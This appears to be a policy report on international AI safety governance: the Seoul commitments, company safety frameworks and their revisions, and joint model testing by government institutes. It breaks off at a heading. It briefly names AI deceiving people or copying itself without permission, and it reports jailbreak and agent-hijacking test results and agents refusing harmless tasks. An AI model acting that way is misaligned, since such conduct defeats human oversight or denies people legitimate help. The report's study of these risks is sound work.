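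### Who signed the Seoul texts

| Text | Signatories | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | Sixteen companies, later twenty | One Chinese company signed, later three |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Joined the discussions but did not sign |

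*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces both government texts. The leaders' declaration came from the same governments that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", a much broader agenda than Britain had set six months earlier. In an annex, they also agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes.

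The leaders also linked the summit series to the G7's work, writing that they would keep supporting "the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima code. For Australia, Singapore and South Korea, which are outside the G7, this was a more specific endorsement than the Friends Group asks of its members.

The ministers' list is close to the list of Bletchley signatories, but it adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials attended in person and took part in the second day's talks on safety. In the press release, the government said it looked forward to "continued engagement" with China but gave no reason for China's absence from the list. China had signed the broad declaration at Bletchley, but American and Chinese officials endorsed no new wording together in Seoul.

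The ministers named two abilities that could make a frontier model severely dangerous: helping non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Britain overstated this when it announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Companies had to publish their own thresholds by the same summit, so the governments' proposals would probably come too late to shape them.

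### What the companies promised

Nine of the original sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that by 7 February 2025 Britain had added 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

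The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), begins by restating all eight of the 2023 White House pledges as current best practice. Companies in Seoul, Abu Dhabi and Beijing thereby accepted promises that Washington had first obtained from American firms. Eight new paragraphs follow, and they amount to this procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
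2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduces it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples. Outsiders need not do the measuring, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or protecting the model's weights from theft.
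4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough. "In the extreme", it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It gives people inside the company responsibility for all this, with enough resources, and keeps improving its methods.
6. It reports publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments and explains what part, if any, outsiders play. It may withhold sensitive details, but should share them with its home government "as appropriate".

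The fourth step goes further than the Hiroshima code, in which the G7 never said what test result should stop a release. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of danger. In the UK government's press release, Donelan, the technology secretary, described the thresholds as levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". That makes them sound more fixed than they are, because a company may release a model that has crossed a threshold once it believes its safeguards have brought the risk back down.

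Companies may also change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons for it. Several have needed this provision.

### One threshold, followed to its consequence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a threshold is supposed to work. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

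In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model to the public. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

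If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company had paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. It also required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many experiments had to stop until they met the new standard.

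These steps delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so the threshold had a practical effect. OpenAI also cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, however, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. Some training of Astra continued under the new controls. The framework arguably allows this, since the halt applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention any government role in the decision.

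### Who published a framework, and who did not

Only four companies had published a safety framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The evaluator METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025, the month after the Paris deadline, including xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

| What they published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
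| A related document | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung wrote one for AI that runs on its devices. A generous count that includes these two puts the number of companies with a published policy at fourteen of twenty. The same six companies still had none in 2026.

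All three Chinese signatories are among the six. However, METR points to a Carnegie Endowment article on a separate set of commitments by Chinese companies that mirror those made in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, did not sign in Seoul and have no framework either.

Mistral's absence is harder to excuse. It had joined the Bletchley testing agreement, and its own government hosted the summit that served as the deadline. In July 2026 Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices. But xAI, which did publish a framework, also received a failing grade. Counting published frameworks is an easy way to measure compliance, but a company can publish one that commits it to very little.

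### Grading the twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out what the frameworks commit companies to. The team, at the nonprofit SaferAI, derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They weighted the criteria by importance within each of four dimensions, which count equally towards the total score.

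| Dimension | What the team looked for | Median | Highest score | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Defined limits and measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
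| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic, and no other company reached 25%. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that, for each criterion, copied the strongest passage from any of the twelve frameworks. It would score three times the median, so the low scores can't all be due to how new the field is. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could already adopt the kinds of audits and risk committees that banks use.

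On the points relevant to the Seoul commitments, companies did fairly well at explaining who decides whether a release goes ahead and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did badly at defining how much risk they would accept. All twelve scored below 25%, mostly because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Thresholds this vague hardly meet the Seoul requirement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

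Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In September 2026, six of the twelve companies made another voluntary pledge, promising the White House independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The benchmark includes many things that nobody promised in Seoul, such as a chief risk officer, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. Like the scores for the White House pledges, those from Stelling and colleagues are based on documents, not behaviour. xAI, for example, got credit for promising to share test results even though it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The team also did not judge whether a process was any good, so a company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold that it had set far too high to catch anything.

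The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria. SaferAI put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that the company has since replaced.

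### How companies have revised their frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let the team compare versions. In its draft of February 2025, xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, that August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of its publications. It also removed the specific capability thresholds in the draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks.

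Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. It had defined one threshold partly as AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, and changed this to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It replaced the names of three internal councils that would review decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself, when deciding whether to deploy a model, to consider how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models.

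OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

Anthropic made the largest change. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this language in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers protect any model that could stand in for scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, even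 against well-resourced attackers. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The company added in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

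The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more favourable view. They pointed out that the old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors lagged behind, and that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Anthropic also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep, but they accepted that reporting an unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than an actual pause.

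Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions both weakened a Seoul promise. The companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for what a rival might do. The text does let companies consider "other relevant risk factors" when they define a threshold, which might include the models already on the market. That reading is possible, but it would let a company accept an otherwise intolerable risk because a competitor had already taken it.

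Anthropic did at least publish its reasons, as the companies had agreed to do in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. Those two companies therefore fell short of their separate promise to explain their changes, even if each could defend its new wording.

### Peer pressure, or promises companies would have kept anyway?

The timing of the companies' safety frameworks is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. The number of published frameworks tripled between September 2024 and March 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that companies had announced more than half of them in 2025. Eight companies are unlikely to have had the same idea within six months by chance. The laws in California and the EU that now require some developers to have such frameworks took shape later, so they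 do not explain the increase before the Paris summit well.

Companies also borrowed from one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that it had drawn on Meta's criteria for choosing risks and on the reports Anthropic prepares before a release. When Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, it hoped others would borrow from it, and it claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

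But that claim also supports the sceptics. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within months, then three of the most important developers had already done what the commitments required before anyone met in Seoul. The British announcement said that companies should publish frameworks "where they have not done so already" (UK government). The other companies could satisfy the deadline with a document that scored 8%, or ignore it, as six did, and lose only some goodwill.

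Each explanation fits part of the record. The deadline probably got most of the eight latecomers to publish when they did, which was useful because outsiders could then compare the documents and notice when a company changed one. There is much less evidence that peer pressure got companies to accept limits they would not have chosen themselves. Since 2025 it may even have encouraged weaker limits. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have policies that take competitors' behaviour into account, so one company that lowers its standards gives the others grounds to lower theirs. Williams and Freund worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would treat its revision as an excuse.

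The companies have still continued to make joint promises. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that agreed to ten principles for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

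## Government testing institutes and their international network

Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own danger thresholds and run their own tests. Governments can use AI safety institutes to check this work. Britain and the United States each announced an institute in the week of the Bletchley Park summit, and the international network of institutes now has ten members. The members have run three joint tests, which taught them a good deal about how to test models, but none of these tests checked a new frontier model before its release.

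### What an institute does

A pre-deployment test starts when a developer gives an institute access to a model. The institute's staff test the model for abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, for example by asking it to break into a simulated company network. They try different instructions and tools to find the limits of what it can do, then report their findings to the developer and their own government. The developer then decides whether to change the model or delay its release.

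Institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But institutes can test an unreleased closed model only if its developer provides it.

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that gave demonstrations at Bletchley Park. Scully told Parliament that companies at the summit had committed to work with the institute so that it could test their frontier models before release. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

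### Access by agreement

The British institute is a directorate of the science department, not a regulator. It has no legal power to demand a model or block a release, so it relies on agreements with developers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

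Funding is less of a problem. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The larger sums in Burnham's announcement, £500 million on top of an earlier £200 million, also cover cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so they are not the institute's budget. The announcement did not give the institute's total budget or staff numbers.

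When testing depends on a company's agreement, the company may show testers more because they can't fine it. But the company can also stop cooperating, or another government can intervene. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased models, a request it reportedly dropped in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). That month, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

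### New names in 2025

In 2023 Scully described a remit that ran from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

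The institute also remained concerned about loss of control after its name changed. In a letter to Burnham in November 2026, its staff wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

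The American change was more political. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented this as a break with regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess rival countries' models and to resist foreign rules that the US government considers a needless burden on American companies. Resisting other countries' rules is hard to reconcile with membership of a network meant to develop shared approaches.

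### From Seoul to San Francisco, and a third change of name

The network began with a Statement of Intent on AI safety science, annexed to the Seoul Declaration. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul Declaration, while Germany and Italy, which did sign it, take part only through the EU.

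The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members' work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing domestic test results. The statement does not commit them to sharing unreleased models or accepting each other's results.

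The members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, when the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The trade press noticed at once that the new name omitted "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The British announcement is about trust, adoption and growth and does not use the word "risk", whereas in San Francisco the members had written about understanding risks and minimising harm.

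### Do two institutes get the same answer?

| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions | 14, in the multilingual test only |
| Second, results in June 2025 | Every member except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on five kinds of harmful request | 10 |
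| Third, results in July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Unnamed models acting as agents, on fraud, data leaks and hacking | 9, for fraud and data leaks |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results of a pilot in which three institutes gave the same model the same tests. That makes the pilot the best evidence on this question. The institutes wanted to study the testing process, so they chose Llama, an open model from Meta, and benchmarks that were already too easy for leading models.

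| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, the first results from Singapore and the United States were 6.5 points apart. The three teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to two settings: how much text the model could produce while reasoning, and how the software picked the final answer out of that text. After the teams corrected these settings, the highest and lowest scores were 1.6 points apart.

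The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause, and debugging could not remove it. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. All three numbers are correct, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with expert help. If a company had promised to add safeguards to any model that scored 80 on such a test, the American institute would have reported that Llama had reached that threshold, and the other two that it had not.

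In the second exercise, the harder problem was deciding what counts as a good answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan ran their own in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

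The members also had a third AI model grade the answers, which is much cheaper than paying people. In Japanese, it disagreed with the human graders 18.9% of the time. In many of these cases, the tested model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For instance, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the AI grader accepted an answer that a human rejected as too encouraging.

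Two institutes can also grade the same reply differently and both be correct, because their national laws differ. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping there was harmless.

The third exercise was the largest. In one half, which Singapore led, two models acted as agents with simulated tools such as email and bank transfers. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller about 23%. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool wrongly. In Farsi, the models sometimes seemed safer than in English because they were worse at carrying out the attacker's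 instructions. The Canadian team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. The two AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The human-graded results also differed slightly between chapters. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, perhaps because the teams treated unscorable answers differently.

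Britain led the other half, on hacking. The British institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each, changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Faults in the test environment were a bigger concern. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task gave the model the wrong file name, which caused four of its ten attempts to fail. An institute that didn't read the transcripts could have reported the models as less dangerous than they were.

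The write-up also swaps two models in its summary of key findings. In the results, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowers the success rate of Model E and leaves Model F unaffected, but the summary reverses this. The error is minor in a methods exercise but would be serious in advice to a minister about which model to worry about.

Two institutes testing the same model can get nearly the same result if they agree on the settings, share their code and check the transcripts. Otherwise, their scores may differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the model. A government that wanted to rely on another's test would need to see the method as well as the result.

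### Does technical cooperation outlast political declarations?

Supporters of this view can point to changes of government in both founding countries. Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute, and Labour has kept it and increased its funding. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset" (Byrne). The United States was still a member of the network in 2026, more than a year into Trump's second term, and its standards agency, NIST, published the members' agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. This makes sense because a government that opposes AI regulation and one that wants more of it can both use a reliable test.

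South Korea and Singapore also ran a joint test, outside the full group, of whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary office tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the test.

Sceptics can reply that the network lasted because its members made it less ambitious, taking "safety" out of the name and moving towards measurement, which is uncontroversial. The United States helped to lead the pilot under Biden but was not among the participants in either of the two exercises reported in 2025, although the hacking tests used software that the American center had written. Technical work is also easier to end than a declaration, since it needs staff, computers and access to models every year.

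Cooperation on testing methods has lasted, as the optimists expected, but access to models has been less reliable, as the sceptics warned. Engineers from countries with very different policies have kept comparing notes, since the technical problems they share remain after an election. But whether a British tester sees an American model before release is a political decision, and the US government has changed its position on it within a single presidency.

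### What governments have used

The network's most practical products are its guides for testers. In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, publish their methods and state how uncertain their results are. They left open how much to disclose about tests for dangerous abilities, since a detailed report could help someone reproduce them.

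A longer guide followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains to outside evaluators how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance out of a model and find faults in the test. It is a useful manual for a new testing company, but it excludes red-teaming, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results, and it leaves most of the detail on agents to other guides. A government deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous would most need common rules on those subjects. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

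Governments have so far influenced the network more than it has influenced them. The July guide builds on a draft by NIST, and the hacking exercise used British statistical software. In their planned talks on comparing risk assessments, the G7 ministers treat the network as a source of expertise but do not adopt any of its methods. The joint test results were not meant to determine whether a model was safe to release, and Seah and colleagues state that the results were not their main focus.

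The British institute has had a more direct effect on its own government. Burnham received its letter on 29 November 2026. The next day he published it, announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Before the G20 meets in Miami, the institute is due to publish proposed international standards for governments to discuss.

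## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the plans for Geneva

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi a year later. Both governments wanted to attract investment and spread the use of AI, and they paid much less attention to severe risks from frontier models than Britain had at Bletchley Park. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia and 86 other countries. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and one of its two priorities includes the safe use of AI.

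### Paris turns to "action"

The French government called its event the AI Action Summit and hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the large turnout made consensus harder to reach but helped President Macron attract investors. France announced that it had secured commitments of more than €109 billion.

The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sets out aims to widen access to AI, make sure it has a good effect on jobs, limit its environmental cost and cooperate more closely on governance. It commits its signatories to few practical steps, mainly a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, more work on environmental effects, and a network of observatories to study AI and employment. The Paris summit was the first in the series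 to discuss AI's energy use, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

About sixty countries signed, including China. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while the Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. According to CSIS, it objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance made the administration's general attitude clear in *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*: "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He wanted to talk about opportunity, and he told the other leaders that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also criticised the EU's laws on online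 content and data protection, and left before the president of the European Commission spoke.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, praised the speech for rejecting the "pessimistic and foreboding" tone of earlier summits. Vance also had a commercial message, warning that partnering with cheap suppliers from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. American officials made a fuller sales pitch in New Delhi.

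Britain's refusal was harder to understand. The government said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the "harder questions" about national security. Five months later, a minister repeated these reasons in a letter to a fellow peer and added that Britain had signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025). Both British objections were about what the statement left out, so it is unsurprising that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

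Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). Their reasons differed, as Washington reportedly thought the statement contained too much international governance, whereas London wanted it to be clearer on the subject.

But the missing security language was probably not Britain's whole reason for refusing to sign in Paris. A year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, as did the United States, although the text mentions neither national security nor global governance. British ministers may have expected less of India's text, or decided that a second refusal would do too much damage.

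### What happened to the safety agenda in Paris

The signatories of the Élysée statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, so CSIS's conclusion that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents is slightly too strong. But the signatories added no plan of their own for severe risks. In Seoul, ministers had hoped to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the statement contains none.

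The Paris summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. According to CSIS, many companies met the deadline, but none presented its framework at the summit, where they showed off new products instead.

Work on safety continued around the summit, though the leaders took little part in it. Some of the hundred or so side events covered safety, and Yoshua Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report there. China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, although it works differently from the American and British institutes. The OECD had opened reporting under the Hiroshima code three days before the summit.

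Many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley Park were very disappointed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, urged countries not to sign such a vague statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### New Delhi's seven pillars

India opened the summit to 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and a senior Indian official described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the series. The summit's declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in full, has seven pillars, or "chakras", each with at least one voluntary initiative.

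| Pillar | What the endorsers favour | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Affordable access for all countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including of open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, for repeating successful uses elsewhere |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
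| Science | More research infrastructure and joint work across borders | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI services that help people take part in society | A platform, not yet named, for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Training for workers, officials and the public | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

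The endorsers only "take note of" or "recognize" these, without promising to join or pay for any of them. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

The endorsers called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust". They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The declaration does not mention testing before release or any duty on developers, and the words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in it. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), a press summary, listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but neither is in the text.

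Officials had settled the wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final version. India still published the declaration a day later than expected. The day before publication, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsers, according to Common Dreams.

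That number kept changing, which is why published figures differ. On 21 February Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, but the headline of the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) counted all 88 as countries. Three days later Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries. The last addition must be Colombia, because an earlier copy of the list, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lacks only Colombia and those three countries. The correct figure is therefore 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

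China's signature may be weak evidence of its interest in the summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that one participant found Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent" because the dates clashed with Chinese New Year.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which leading international developers and some Indian companies endorsed. According to Nolan, the companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to do more to test their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

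The second promise is also relevant to safety. The network of testing institutes found that safeguards are often weaker outside English, so a company that tests properly in Kiswahili may find dangers that an English test would miss. But neither promise deals with how capable a model may become before its developer has to stop. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that child safety, national security and loss of control came up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but were absent from the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who favours binding international agreements, was glad that there were any commitments at all.

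### Why the United States signed this time

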